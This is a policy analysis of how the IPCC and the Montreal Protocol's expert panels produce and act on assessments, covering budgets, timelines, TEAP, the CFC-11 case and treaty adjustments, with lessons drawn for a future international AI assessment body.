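The United States pulled out of the Hangzhou session days before it began and has since withdrawn from the panel. The clearest effect so far is financial. Table.Media's *IPCC* (2026) reported in March that the withdrawal had put the budget under significant pressure. The IPCC pays for meetings, translation and the travel of experts from developing countries out of a trust fund that depends heavily on voluntary contributions. Inger Andersen, head of the UN Environment Programme, warned in Bangkok that the fund had spent more than it received for several years and would run out before the cycle ended if this continued.

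The panel's chair, Jim Skea, was less worried. In Carbon Brief's *IPCC* (2026) report on the Bangkok meeting, he said that only the worst combinations of low contributions and high spending would cause real difficulty during AR7. He also said that other countries had made up the shortfall during the first Trump administration. Sweden had already promised to raise its contribution by 150%.

The IPCC nearly came to a halt in 2026 because it lacked permission to spend money. Its budget has to list the meetings planned for each year, and the rival timelines require different meetings from 2027 onwards. Some countries therefore objected to budget proposals that seemed to favour the other side's dates. The Addis Ababa session ended without a timeline or a budget. In Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026) on what happened next, Fabrice Lambert, a Chilean delegate, explained that without an agreed budget the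 secretariat is not allowed to spend even the money it has.

Governments met again online in early December and agreed on a partial budget for 2027, which Skea called a "severe compromise". More than 30 African countries had warned that poor connections and time differences would make it hard to take part. Hamid Abakar Souleymane, a negotiator from Chad, said fewer than ten managed to. The official announcement said the panel could continue work on all its planned reports. Carbon Brief's *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* (2026) reports that Robert Vautard, who co-chairs Working Group I, called the announcement "misleading" because the work would go on under very difficult conditions.

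The panel deferred the timeline to its next session, in Singapore in March 2027. Skea had said earlier that publishing all three volumes in time for the stocktake would require a decision by the end of 2026. If he was right, the countries that wanted 2029 may already have got most of what they asked for, although the panel never agreed to it.

### When the calendar needs consensus

In a body that decides by consensus, a government that wants a later date can get it without persuading the others, by withholding its agreement until the earlier date is no longer possible. Governments that want the earlier date have no equivalent tactic. The IPCC's rules ask it to coordinate its sessions with related international meetings, but only "to the extent possible", so governments can still refuse.

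The scientists have so far kept working despite the blockage. The panel has approved their work one year at a time, and 650 people attended the first joint meeting of lead authors in Paris in December 2025. Yearly approval worked because the rival timelines called for the same meetings in the early years, but from 2027 they call for different ones. If the volumes are late, governments will probably bring other evidence to the stocktake, such as the UN Environment Programme's annual reports on emissions. Those reports are useful, but governments have not agreed their wording line by line, and Hare fears that weaker sources will also fill the gap.

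An AI assessment could avoid this problem if its founding mandate fixed the publication dates, so that governments would need consensus to delay a report rather than to publish it.

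## How do the ozone treaty's expert panels answer governments' questions faster?

The countries that joined the Montreal Protocol avoided the IPCC's fight over dates by writing a deadline into the treaty. Article 6 calls for an assessment of the science, environmental effects, technology and economics at least every four years. The countries use these assessments to judge whether their limits on ozone-depleting substances are adequate. Between assessments, they can send narrower questions to the same experts and often have an answer by their next annual meeting.

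### Three panels and a fixed deadline

The Scientific Assessment Panel reports on the ozone layer and the gases that damage it. The Environmental Effects Assessment Panel studies what extra ultraviolet radiation does to people, plants and materials. The Technology and Economic Assessment Panel (TEAP) works out what could replace a controlled substance, how soon and at what cost. The parties approved four panels in 1989, according to *Assessment Panels*, an archived history, but the technology and economics panels soon merged. The Ozone Secretariat, the treaty's administrative office, counts nine full assessments since 1991 in *Ensuring the viability of Montreal Protocol operations* (2026).

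The tenth assessment is almost finished. The parties asked all three panels to deliver by 31 December 2026. The scientific panel has released its executive summary, and its full report is due at the end of the month (US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* website, 2026). In 2027 the panels' co-chairs will combine the three assessments in a synthesis report, and the parties will then decide what the next assessment should cover.

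The schedule NOAA published for the scientific assessment is much shorter than the IPCC's. Chapter teams formed in January and February 2025, and the executive summary was due about 20 months later, in September 2026. The IPCC's last science volume took more than twice as long from the same stage. Much of the difference is in writing time. The ozone authors had about six months to produce their first full drafts, whereas the IPCC's authors had 15. Outside experts had about a month to review those drafts, half the time the IPCC allows.

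The panel's co-chairs, steering committee, lead authors, review editors and invited reviewers agree on the main messages at a review meeting, according to the Ozone Secretariat. Government delegates do not approve the summary line by line. For 2026, the review meeting was held in Geneva over five days in July.

Journals had to accept every paper cited in the ozone treaty's current scientific assessment by 1 June 2026. That is three to four months before the release of the executive summary and seven months before the full report, a slightly longer lag than for the IPCC's science volume. By the time the next full report appears in 2030, the newest evidence in the current one will be about four and a half years old. That is probably acceptable because the ozone layer takes decades to recover. When the treaty's parties need answers sooner, they turn to the Technology and Economic Assessment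 Panel (TEAP).

### How TEAP reports every year

TEAP has 19 members and five standing technical committees, each with 14 to 38 members. The committees cover foams, fire suppression, refrigeration, medical and chemical uses, and methyl bromide, a gas that kills pests in soil and in traded goods. When the parties ask a question outside the committees' usual work, TEAP sets up a temporary task force.

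The work follows the diplomatic calendar. In 2025 the committees mostly met between late March and late April, and TEAP met straight afterwards to combine their results. Its reports normally come out in May, a working group of all the parties discusses them in July, and the annual Meeting of the Parties takes decisions around November. Some questions are permanent. TEAP's *2026 Progress Report* (2026) lists updates on each industrial sector, which the parties first requested in a 1992 decision.

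TEAP can work this quickly mainly because its experts are already in place. A committee skips most of the planning and recruitment that slow the IPCC down, since its members know the subject and one another, and the parties' decision sets the questions. The arrangement is also cheap. In 2025 the meetings of all three panels cost the treaty's trust fund about $22,000, plus $316,000 for travel by experts from developing countries, together about 6% of the fund's spending.

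The system is cheap because its experts are volunteers. In July 2026 TEAP told governments that it depended on more than 150 volunteers and had trouble paying for meetings and keeping up with its growing workload, according to IISD's *Summary report, 13–17 July 2026* (2026). In November the parties allowed the foam and methyl bromide committees to report every two years unless someone needs an answer sooner. The secretariat had also outlined a cheaper arrangement under which all the panels' progress reports could come out once every four years. The parties have not adopted this arrangement, which would remove much of what makes the system fast.

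Nine of TEAP's 19 members come from developing countries, compared with only six of the 66 people counted for the scientific panel's review meeting. If legitimacy depends partly on who takes part, TEAP has the better claim to it.

### One request from decision to decision

In November 2025, in Nairobi, the parties asked TEAP how much money the Multilateral Fund would need for 2027 to 2029. The fund pays developing countries' extra costs of giving up controlled substances. TEAP formed a task force, which reported in May 2026, about six months after the request. It estimated that the fund would need between $1.282 billion and $1.755 billion.

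Governments spent much of the July meeting in Bangkok questioning that figure. Japan asked about the assumption that 19 developing countries would all ratify the treaty's latest amendment in time, and the task force conceded that this was optimistic. The United States complained that the estimates were based on "maximalist" scenarios. Cuba and several small island states thought the figures left too little for countries that use small amounts of refrigerant but still have to train technicians and run a licensing system. By Friday the delegates had agreed on a list of recalculations, including estimates based on the actual costs of past projects.

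The revised range was $1.230 billion to $1.692 billion, as allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026) reported from the November meeting in Kigali. In the early hours of the last day, the parties settled on $695 million. According to the Ozone Secretariat, $360 million of that is new contributions and $335 million is carried over from earlier years.

TEAP therefore answered a complicated question twice within a year, but its prompt answers did not settle the matter. Governments agreed on little more than half of its lower estimate, though they may still have considered its advice. Donors had argued in July that the previous round of funding far exceeded what countries could spend, and the $335 million left over gives that argument some support.

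The July meeting serves some of the same purpose as the IPCC's review rounds. Governments test the assumptions while there is still time to change them, and they know which ones matter because they are about to make the decision. They could also steer the calculation towards the answer they want. TEAP limits this risk by publishing its first estimate before the bargaining starts, so anyone can see how much a revised figure differs from it.

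### The yearly review of exemptions

The panels routinely answer questions about exemptions. After the treaty bans a substance, a government can still ask to produce or use a limited amount of it. For most substances, it must show that the use is essential and that no feasible alternative exists. A use is essential if it is necessary for health or safety or critical for the functioning of society. For critical uses of methyl bromide, the government must instead show that going without the gas would cause significant market disruption and that farmers have no technically and economically feasible substitute.

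Governments submit their nominations for exemptions early in the year. The relevant committee checks the claims and can recommend the full amount, a smaller amount or nothing, or say that it needs more information. It sends its interim view to the mid-year meeting. The government can then supply more evidence, the committee issues a final report, and the parties decide at the end of the year. Exemptions usually cover only a year or two, so a government that wants to continue has to apply again with current evidence. The parties exempted about 16,000 tonnes of methyl bromide for 2005, and by the early 2020s the yearly total had fallen to a few dozen tonnes.

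This procedure requires the applicant to find the evidence. The committee has no staff of its own to investigate farms, but a government that wants methyl bromide for its growers has a strong reason to send data on time. It also has a reason to send data that favour its case. In *From Precaution to Profit* (2013), the sociologist Brian Gareau argues that American strawberry growers, with their government's support, used the exemptions to slow the phase-out. Exempted tonnage later fell, which suggests that they delayed the phase-out but did not stop it.

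The essential-use process may soon have to handle a harder case. Aircraft still use recycled stocks of halon 1301, a banned fire suppressant, in their engines and cargo holds. TEAP's fire suppression committee expects those stocks to run out around 2035, give or take four years, but aircraft now in production will depend on the substance for at least 50 years. An annual review is an awkward way to manage such a long-term need. In July, about a decade before the expected shortage, the committee suggested that the parties might want to change the process before airlines and other users apply.

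### The CFC-11 case

CFC-11 is a gas that manufacturers once used mainly to make insulating foam. The treaty ended its production worldwide by 2010, apart from exempted uses. Nobody needs to visit a factory to check on this, because CFC-11 survives for about 50 years in the air and mixes around the globe. Scientists can work out total emissions from

E = ΔB + B/τ

where B is the amount in the atmosphere, ΔB is its change over a year, and τ is the average lifetime of the gas. In round numbers, the air around 2010 held 5 million tonnes of CFC-11, and sunlight destroyed about 100,000 tonnes a year. The total was falling by only about 50,000 tonnes a year, so roughly 50,000 tonnes must have been entering. Most of that was leaking from old foam and equipment.

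In May 2018, Stephen Montzka of NOAA and colleagues published *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11* in *Nature*. The concentration of the gas in the atmosphere had fallen steadily from 2002 to 2012, but after that it fell only about half as fast. Using a simple model, the team estimated that annual emissions had risen by 13,000 tonnes, plus or minus 5,000, or about 25%. More detailed simulations confirmed an increase, but it could have been up to 50% smaller because changes in the upper atmosphere might explain some of the slowdown. Countries had reported almost no production since 2006, so the team suspected that somebody was making CFC-11 without reporting it.

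| Date | Event | Who was responsible |
|---|---|---|
| After 2012 | Emissions rise | Unreported producers and users |
| May 2018 | *Nature* paper reports the rise | Monitoring scientists |
| July 2018 | Investigators name foam makers in China | Environmental Investigation Agency |
| November 2018 | Parties ask two panels for reports | Governments |
| May 2019 | First TEAP task force report | TEAP |
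| May 2019 | *Nature* paper traces much of the rise to eastern China | Monitoring scientists |
| September 2019 | Final TEAP task force report | TEAP |
| February 2021 | Two *Nature* papers report the fall | Monitoring scientists |
| 2021 | Final report on CFC-11 | Scientific Assessment Panel |

At their next annual meeting, in Quito in November 2018, the parties asked the scientific panel to assemble the evidence on emissions and TEAP to examine where the gas could be coming from. TEAP's task force compared the possible sources and concluded that the most likely cause of the rise was new production for use in closed-cell foam, a kind of insulation that traps the gas in small bubbles. Other sources, including leaks from existing foam, were unlikely to explain it. The task force delivered its final report ten months after the request.

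*Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations* (2019), by Matthew Rigby and colleagues, traced much of the global rise to its source. It used measurements from Gosan in South Korea and Hateruma in Japan, two stations that often receive air from the Chinese mainland. Pollution arrives at such stations in pulses, and a model of the winds shows where each pulse came from. Emissions from eastern China were 7,000 ± 3,000 tonnes a year higher in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012, which accounted for at least 40% to 60% of the global rise. Most of the increase in eastern China came from around the provinces of Shandong and Hebei.

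CFC-11 emissions had stopped rising by 2019. Montzka and colleagues reported in *A decline in global CFC-11 emissions during 2018−2019* (2021) that emissions had dropped by 18,000 tonnes in a single year, to 52,000 tonnes, close to the 2008–2012 average. A companion study led by Sunyoung Park found that annual emissions from eastern China were about 10,000 tonnes lower than in 2014–2017. Some of the illegally made gas is still trapped in buildings and will leak out for decades, but both teams thought the damage to the ozone layer would be limited.

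### Who deserves the credit?

The monitoring networks discovered the rise and found its location. The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, named factories after its investigators got foam makers in ten Chinese provinces to admit using CFC-11. Chinese authorities then inspected foam companies and closed illegal plants. The treaty's expert panels made none of these findings, though people often tell this story as a success for the treaty's experts.

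The timing also makes it unlikely that the panels' reports caused the fall. Park and colleagues found that emissions of two related chemicals, carbon tetrachloride and CFC-12, dropped a year or two before those of CFC-11. They took this as a sign that production in eastern China declined during 2017 and 2018, largely before the parties asked the panels anything. The scientific panel's final report appeared two years after emissions had returned to normal. Publicity and Chinese enforcement in 2018 probably explain more of the fall than the reports do, though the evidence is not enough to separate their effects from those of changes that began earlier.

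The panels supplied an agreed explanation. In 2018 a government could still have blamed old refrigerators or unusual weather in the stratosphere. TEAP's experts knew how foam is made and how fast it leaks, which atmospheric chemists would have struggled to work out alone, and their report made such excuses much harder to defend. Scientists at the agencies that run the monitoring stations also help write the scientific assessments. The panel could move quickly partly because its members already knew the data.

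The slowest step came before any panel was involved. More than five years passed between the start of the rise and the first paper, because researchers needed several years of data to be sure it was more than natural variation. TEAP then took less than a year, so even an answer within a week would have shortened the whole process very little.

### Gaps in the monitoring network

The Gosan and Hateruma stations happened to be where they could detect the factories' emissions. Rigby and colleagues found no significant increase elsewhere, but they could check only regions with suitable stations, and a large part of the global rise was never traced to a location. If the same factories had been in a region without stations, scientists would have seen the global increase but had no good way to trace it.

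Governments know about the problem. By July 2026 a committee advising them had identified ten possible sites for new stations in southern Asia, South-East Asia, southern Africa, the Middle East and central South America. Brazil, South Africa and Viet Nam had offered to host one, and the EU was raising €4.5 million. But IISD reports that Saudi Arabia and India insisted that stations be voluntary and not be used for enforcement, while Iran asked whether neighbours within a station's range would have to consent. In November the parties failed to agree on arrangements for host countries and took no decision. Meanwhile the existing network is shrinking, and the World Meteorological Organization warned in September that the ability to track the ozone layer's long-term recovery was disappearing, according to Arete News' *Ozone recovery advances as the global monitoring network shrinks* (2026).

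The panels answered questions about a second gas, HFC-23, as promptly as they had about CFC-11, but it is not clear who is responsible for the emissions. HFC-23 is a powerful greenhouse gas that forms as a by-product in certain chemical plants, and the air contains more of it than countries' reports account for. The parties asked both panels about this in 2023 and had their answers in 2024. They discussed the discrepancy again in 2025 and 2026, and at the last meeting they encouraged countries to share data voluntarily and asked the scientific panel for more analysis. Measurements close enough to the sources have been missing, and perhaps the will to collect them has been too.

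### Why engineers from industry sit on TEAP

Whether a factory can switch to another chemical depends on details that rarely appear in journals, such as whether a seal will hold or a supplier can deliver enough. People who design refrigerators or fire extinguishers know these things, so TEAP and its committees include them alongside academics, officials and consultants. If a company says a change is impossible, many of the other members would have to take its word for it, but an engineer from a rival firm may know that the rival has already made the change.

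The search for a replacement for halon 1301 shows that knowledge from industry is useful but hard to judge. The fire suppression committee told governments that aircraft makers would not commit to 2-BTP, a promising replacement, until they were sure it would stay legal for 12 to 25 years. The EU may restrict 2-BTP as part of a wider measure against PFAS, a large family of long-lasting fluorine compounds. A panel without industry contacts might not have learned the real reason for the delay. But airlines and chemical companies would also benefit if regulators believed that strict PFAS rules would hold up safer aircraft. When TEAP called for governments to align their rules on PFAS, the EU questioned it, and TEAP replied that it was always "policy neutral". Its call still sounds close to policy advice, even if the technical point behind it is right.

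Companies and trade groups also host some committee meetings. The Ozone Secretariat records that the refrigeration committee met in 2025 at Danfoss, a Danish maker of cooling components, and as the guest of Midea, a Chinese manufacturer of air conditioners. In 2024 the foam committee met at the offices of a European trade association for foam chemicals. Free rooms help a treaty that is short of money, and they do not show that the hosts influenced any conclusion, but a more cautious body would probably avoid the appearance of influence.

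TEAP's terms of reference, which the parties set in 2012, say that members serve as individuals and may not take instructions from a government or company. Members must disclose their financial and professional interests every year, and anyone with a serious conflict must stay out of the work it affects. The parties appoint TEAP's members for terms of up to four years. Neither of the other panels has such terms of reference, which makes sense because TEAP's findings affect the sales of particular products.

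Disclosure cannot remove a bias that a whole industry shares. Rival firms will correct one another about whose product works best, but they may all prefer to believe that their plants leak very little. The treaty does not restrict ozone-depleting substances that factories use up as feedstock, the raw material for other chemicals. This exemption was based on the assumption that only 0.5% of the amount produced would escape. *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer* (Reimann, Western and colleagues, 2026) challenges that assumption. A committee of chemical engineers can estimate leakage from plant records, and air measurements then show whether the estimate was too low. TEAP can rely on industry experts because others can check their figures in this way.

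### What AI lacks and what it may share

CFC-11 from a hidden workshop in Shandong reaches an instrument in South Korea whether or not the workshop's owner cooperates. A company that trains a powerful model and keeps it for internal use emits nothing that outsiders can sample in this way, so an AI panel would depend much more on access to the company's own data. Independent testers can partly make up for this by examining a model once it is public, but by then the company may have been using it for months.

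AI models are also harder to define than chemicals. The ozone treaty covers roughly a hundred chemicals, and a molecule of CFC-11 made today is the same as one made in 1987. A test result for an AI model may no longer hold after the developer updates the model or a user connects it to new tools. Few companies can train frontier AI, just as few once made most of the world's CFCs. But anyone with enough computing power can copy and alter a model whose weights are public, and the CFC-11 case shows how large an effect small producers can have when official counts miss them.

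TEAP's calendar would be too slow for questions about what the newest AI model can do, because models' time horizons (the length of tasks they can complete) can grow several times over between a request and a decision. It would work better for questions about costs or whether a safeguard is feasible.

Other parts of the design should transfer more easily. AI companies employ many of the people who know how a safeguard works and what it costs, so an AI panel has the same reason to include them and would need similar rules on disclosure and recusal. Standing committees on topics such as cybersecurity or biological misuse could start on a question the day it arrived. Like TEAP, they would need a client that meets regularly and has a decision to make. The exemption procedure may be the most useful part to copy. If a developer needed permission to do something and had to renew it every few months,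 it would have a reason to bring the panel new evidence, although someone independent would still have to check that evidence.

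## How does the ozone treaty tighten its limits without a new treaty?

When the Montreal Protocol's expert panels find that a limit is too weak, governments can change it at their annual meeting, and the new limit binds countries without ratification. The treaty calls this an adjustment. The Ozone Secretariat's *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol* lists seven meetings at which the parties agreed adjustments, the first in 1990 and the latest in 2018.

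### How an adjustment works

Paragraph 9 of the Ozone Secretariat's *Article 2* sets out the procedure. On the basis of the panels' assessments, the parties may change the size or timing of cuts in any substance the treaty already controls. They may also change the ratings for how much each substance harms the ozone layer or warms the climate, which determine how heavily a tonne of it counts.

The secretariat must send any proposal to all parties at least six months before the meeting that will consider it. At the meeting, the parties must make "every effort" to reach consensus. If they fail, they can vote as a last resort. The proposal then needs two thirds of the parties present and voting, including a majority of the developing countries and a majority of the others. Suppose 110 developing countries and 40 others vote. The proposal needs 100 votes, including at least 56 from the developing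 countries and 21 from the others. Twenty of the 40 could therefore block a change that the remaining 130 countries wanted.

Under the original 1987 text, given in an earlier version of the Ozone Secretariat's *Article 2*, the two-thirds majority in the fallback vote had to represent at least half of total consumption of the controlled substances. Large users could block a change, but developing countries, which used little, had almost no weight. An amendment agreed in London in 1990 replaced this test with the two separate majorities.

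Once the parties have decided, the UN Secretary-General, who keeps the treaty's official records, notifies every government. The adjustment enters into force six months after that notice unless the decision says otherwise. Because the notice takes a while to go out, adjustments in the 1990s generally took effect eight to ten months after the decision. For example, the parties agreed a set of adjustments in Vienna on 7 December 1995, and the United Nations' *Adoption of Adjustments* (1996) gives 5 August 1996 as the date most of them took effect. Including the six months' notice given before the decision, a tightening took at least 14 months from proposal to binding rule.

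Adding a new substance takes longer because the parties have to amend the treaty. An amendment enters into force only after enough countries ratify it, and it binds only those that have ratified it. Later adjustments to the new substance's limits also bind only those countries.

### The main tightenings

The table lists the adjustments that tightened limits. Most concern CFCs or their replacements, HCFCs (hydrochlorofluorocarbons), which damage the ozone layer less. The decisions refer to "assessments" without naming them, so the last column gives the latest full assessment before each meeting.

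| Meeting | In force | Main change | Latest assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| London, June 1990 | March 1991 | CFCs: developed countries to stop by 2000, instead of a 50% cut by 1998 | 1989 |
| Copenhagen, November 1992 | September 1993 | CFCs: developed countries to stop by 1996 | 1991 |
| Vienna, December 1995 | August 1996 | HCFCs: slightly lower cap for developed countries | 1994 |
| Montreal, September 1997 | June 1998 | Methyl bromide: developed countries to stop by 2005 instead of 2010 | 1994 |
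| Beijing, December 1999 | July 2000 | CFCs: less production for sale to developing countries | 1998 |
| Montreal, September 2007 | 2008 | HCFCs: developing countries to stop by 2030 instead of 2040 | 2006 |

These dates have exceptions for essential uses or for servicing old equipment. The seventh adjustment, agreed in Quito in 2018, slightly widened the permitted uses of HCFCs rather than tightening the limits.

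The text of an adjustment can be very short. To lower the HCFC cap in 1995, the parties replaced the words "three point one" with "two point eight", as the Ozone Secretariat's *Adjustments agreed at the Seventh Meeting of the Parties* records. The figure is the percentage of a country's 1989 CFC consumption that forms one part of its HCFC cap. The parties did not have to renegotiate the definitions, the reporting rules or the rest of the treaty.

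### From a 50% cut to a full phase-out

The 1987 treaty required developed countries to cut consumption of five CFCs to 80% of the 1986 level from mid-1993 and to 50% from mid-1998. The second cut would go ahead unless two thirds of the parties, representing two thirds of consumption, decided otherwise in light of the assessments. A government that wanted to stop it would have needed that majority, whereas a single IPCC member can delay a report by withholding its agreement.

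New evidence soon made these cuts look too small. In March 1988 the Ozone Trends Panel, an international group of scientists, reported ozone losses about three times greater than expected. The treaty's own panels published their first reports in 1989. In London in June 1990, the parties agreed to end CFC use in developed countries by 2000. They also promised, in the Ozone Secretariat's *Annex I*, to review the schedule in 1992 "with the objective of accelerating" it. The next full assessment was ready in 1991, in time for that review, and in Copenhagen the parties moved the end date up from 2000 to 1996.

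Here is how much of its 1986 consumption a developed country could use in a given year under each version:

| Year | 1987 treaty | After London | After Copenhagen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1994 | 80% | 100% | 25% |
| 1996 | 80% | 50% | 0% |
| 1997 | 80% | 15% | 0% |
| 2000 | 50% | 0% | 0% |

The London changes loosened one step and tightened the rest. They dropped the 20% cut due in 1993 and set a new first cut for 1995. That cut never applied to developed countries because the Copenhagen schedule replaced it before it took effect. Developing countries had until 2010 to complete their phase-out, as the US Environmental Protection Agency explains in *Amendments to the Montreal Protocol*.

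How long this took depends on which finding you count from. The London adjustments entered into force on 7 March 1991, according to the Marine Mammal Commission's *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances That Deplete the Ozone Layer*. That was three years after the Ozone Trends Panel reported and about a year and a half after the treaty's own panels did. The *Handbook Montreal Protocol Ozone* says the Copenhagen adjustments entered into force on 22 September 1993, roughly two years after the 1991 assessment and ten months after governments agreed to them.

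The ten-month delay probably mattered less than it might seem, because companies could start changing their products before the rule had legal force. The 75% cut applied from January 1994, little more than three months after the Copenhagen adjustments became binding, but companies had known about it since the Copenhagen meeting, 13 months before it applied.

### Substances outside the list

Adjustments cover only substances on the treaty's lists, and companies can switch to unlisted ones. They replaced many CFCs and HCFCs with HFCs (hydrofluorocarbons), which do not threaten the ozone layer but are powerful greenhouse gases. The Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026) reports that by 2016 HFC consumption was growing by 10% to 15% a year, a pace that doubles it every five to seven years. The phase-out of CFCs had helped create this demand, but the parties could not use an adjustment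 to limit it.

They had to negotiate an amendment instead. The Ozone Secretariat's *Ozone Timeline* records six years of discussion before governments agreed, in Dubai in 2015, to work towards one. They adopted the Kigali Amendment on 15 October 2016, and it entered into force on 1 January 2019. Limits started that year for developed countries and in 2024 for most developing countries, and will start in 2028 for the rest. By October 2026, 175 of the treaty's 198 parties had ratified the amendment.

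Part of the delay was probably not procedural, because governments first had to accept that an ozone treaty could control gases that don't deplete ozone. They justified this by pointing to the parent convention of 1985, which also covers changes in the climate that affect the ozone layer. Now that HFCs are on the list, the parties can tighten the limits on them by adjustment, which should not take another seven years of negotiation.

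The treaty still does not control nitrous oxide, which comes largely from farming. In July 2026 Lesotho called it the last uncontrolled ozone-depleting substance and proposed asking the panels for information about it. IISD reports that Bahrain, Saudi Arabia and others objected that new commitments would put existing ones at risk and that many developing countries depend on farming. Russia denied that nitrous oxide has any connection to atmospheric ozone. Lesotho withdrew the proposal so that African countries could consult further, but it may bring it back. The adjustment procedure starts with an assessment, and governments did not agree to request one for nitrous oxide.

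### The vote that nobody has used

Through July 2026 the parties had never taken a vote, so they must have agreed every adjustment by consensus. They came close to voting that month over a seat on the committee that examines breaches of the treaty. Megumi Seki, head of the secretariat, hoped they could avoid a vote, which IISD notes "would be a first under the Montreal Protocol". The regional group concerned settled on Azerbaijan, and governments elected the new members by acclamation, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Report of the Sixth Extraordinary Meeting of the Parties* (2026).

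The option to vote may influence negotiations even if it is never used, because a government that expects to lose a vote has a reason to compromise. It would not have that reason if it could block the change alone. But consensus may also have held because nobody proposed anything that an important country was determined to resist. We cannot tell from the record of adjustments which explanation is right, or what would happen if a large producer lost a vote and had to cut production.

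### Does the procedure deserve the credit?

Some legal scholars see the power to adjust limits as the main way the treaty achieved its goals. They call it radical because governments agree in advance to be bound by later decisions. This power also allowed countries to start with modest limits in 1987, when no good substitute for CFCs was in sight and industry expected any replacement to be expensive.

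In the 1990s, the parties agreed both adjustments and an amendment at each of their meetings in London, Copenhagen and Montreal, with the same delegates and assessments for both. Comparing the two gives a rough idea of how much the adjustment procedure contributed. The adjustments entered into force in 1991, 1993 and 1998, and the amendments in 1992, 1994 and 1999, so the procedure saved about a year for countries that ratified promptly. It saved far more for slower countries, because the amendments of the 1990s were not all universally ratified until 2014. The comparison is imperfect because the amendments covered different substances, but it suggests that adjustments made decisions apply sooner and more widely. It does not explain why governments agreed to the decisions.

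Money is a large part of that explanation. In London the parties agreed to phase out CFCs and set up the Multilateral Fund. They made the link between limits and funding explicit in 2007 in the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XIX/6*, which speeds up the phase-out of HCFCs and says the fund's money must be "stable and sufficient to meet all agreed incremental costs" of compliance.

The 2007 deal shows why developing countries wanted that sentence. Under the old schedule, given in the *Summary of Revisions to the Montreal Protocol* (1993), developed countries could use 35% of their HCFC baseline in 2010, 10% in 2015 and 0.5% in 2020. The 2007 adjustment lowered the 2010 figure to 25% and kept the other two. Developing countries had to freeze their use in 2013, cut it by 10% in 2015, 35% in 2020 and 67.5% in 2025, and stop in 2030, apart from a small allowance for servicing until 2040. They took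 on most of the new obligations, so they probably wouldn't have agreed without a promise of funding.

The US Environmental Protection Agency's *Recent International Developments in Saving the Ozone Layer* traces the deal to six proposals, including ones from Argentina and Brazil, Mauritania, Mauritius and Micronesia, so rich countries did not simply impose it.

Substitutes mattered as much as money. Governments could end CFC use quickly in part because many users could switch to HCFCs and later to HFCs. They supported the Kigali Amendment partly because substitutes already existed for many uses of HFCs. Where users had no replacement they considered good enough, as with methyl bromide, governments kept granting exemptions.

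The timing of the adjustments also suggests that the procedure does not deserve all the credit. Five of the seven meetings that agreed adjustments took place between 1990 and 1999, and only two since, although the rules have hardly changed. The slowdown is weak evidence, because there was less left to tighten once most substances had an end date. But if the procedure alone drove the tightening, the pace should have depended less on the availability of substitutes and funding.

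Scientific evidence, substitutes and funding probably explain why governments agreed to stricter limits, and the procedure explains why those limits became binding in under a year. The conditions for another large tightening look less favourable now. Governments gave the fund a record $965 million for 2024 to 2026, about half of it left over from earlier years. The Ozone Secretariat's figure for 2027 to 2029 is $695 million, which is 28% lower. Developing countries have less reason to accept earlier dates if they doubt the fund will cover their costs.

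### Features that an AI agreement could copy

Four features of the procedure do not depend on chemistry: the treaty lists what it controls, the limits are numbers that can be changed, reviews are scheduled, and countries consent to changes in advance.

Because of the list, governments know what they are agreeing to let others change. An AI agreement might list models trained with more than a certain amount of computing power, or a particular duty such as reporting serious incidents. But a developer that reached similar capabilities with less computing power would fall outside the rule, as HFCs once fell outside the ozone treaty, and governments might need years to agree on a new entry. The choice of what to list therefore matters more than how quickly the limits can change.

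A number is easy to change only if its meaning stays the same from year to year, so a benchmark score would be a poor choice. The number of days a developer has to report an incident would be safer, because its meaning would not change as models became more capable.

The scheduled review gives governments a date on which they must reconsider the limit. In London, governments also agreed that the 1992 review of the CFC schedule would aim for faster cuts, so countries that wanted them did not have to persuade the others to reopen the subject. An AI agreement would need much more frequent reviews, and its drafters might not want to fix their direction in advance, because evidence could show that a rule was either too weak or useless.

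Consent in advance saves the most time but is probably the hardest feature to obtain. Governments accepted it in the ozone treaty along with protections such as the required assessment, the notice period, the attempt at consensus and the separate majorities. Countries that compete over AI would probably ask for at least as much protection. Some domestic AI laws already let officials change certain details without new legislation, but a government that delegates power to its own officials gives up less than one that lets other countries bind it.

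The treaty's waiting periods would also have to be shorter for rules about frontier AI, because six months' notice before a meeting and six months before entry into force add up to a year. If governments had to choose, the notice seems more worth keeping, because small delegations need it to consult their experts. The wait after the meeting could be a few weeks, and each rule could have its own deadline based on how long companies need to comply.

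## How much sooner do special reports and emergency assessments arrive?

A government that cannot wait for a full assessment can ask for a special report, which usually takes about three years, or a rapid assessment, which takes from a day or two to a few months. Special reports save time by covering less. Rapid assessments skip some steps, mainly government approval and much of the outside review, and some have needed corrections within weeks.

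### The 1.5°C report

In December 2015 the countries that adopted the Paris Agreement invited the IPCC to report in 2018 on the effects of 1.5°C of global warming and on ways to stay within that limit. According to the report's *Preface*, experts met in Geneva in August 2016 to plan the report, and governments approved the outline in Bangkok that October. They approved the summary line by line in Incheon, South Korea, in October 2018, 34 months after the invitation.

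The table compares the steps of the 1.5°C report with those of the AR6 science volume and of a special report on cities that the IPCC plans to finish in 2027. The 1.5°C dates come from the IPCC's *Sixth Assessment Report (AR6) Products, Outline of the Special Report on 1.5°C* (2016) and a later working timetable, the *SR1.5 Schedule*. The schedule for the cities report comes from a decision by the IPCC (2024).

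| Step | 1.5°C report | Cities report (planned) | AR6 science volume |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start to scoping meeting | 8 months | 8 years | 19 months |
| Governments approve the outline | 2 months | 4 months | 4 months |
| Selection of authors | 3 months | 4 months | 4 months |
| First draft | 6 months | 10 months | 15 months |
| First review | 8 weeks | 8 weeks | 8 weeks |
| Revision | 3 months | 5 months | 8 months |
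| Second review | 7 weeks | 8 weeks | 14 weeks |
| Revision | 3 months | 5 months | 11 months |
| Governments comment on the summary | 7 weeks | 8 weeks | 7 weeks |
| Preparation for approval | 10 weeks | 5 weeks | 5 weeks |
| Line-by-line approval | 6 days | 5 days | 12 days |
| Total from outline to approval | 24 months | 31 months | 47 months |

The 1.5°C report took 36 months less than the science volume. Faster writing and revising saved about 21 of those months, and faster planning saved about 13. The IPCC saved almost no time on review. Reviewers and governments had 22 weeks to comment on drafts, compared with 29 for the science volume, but nearly six of those 29 weeks were added during the pandemic.

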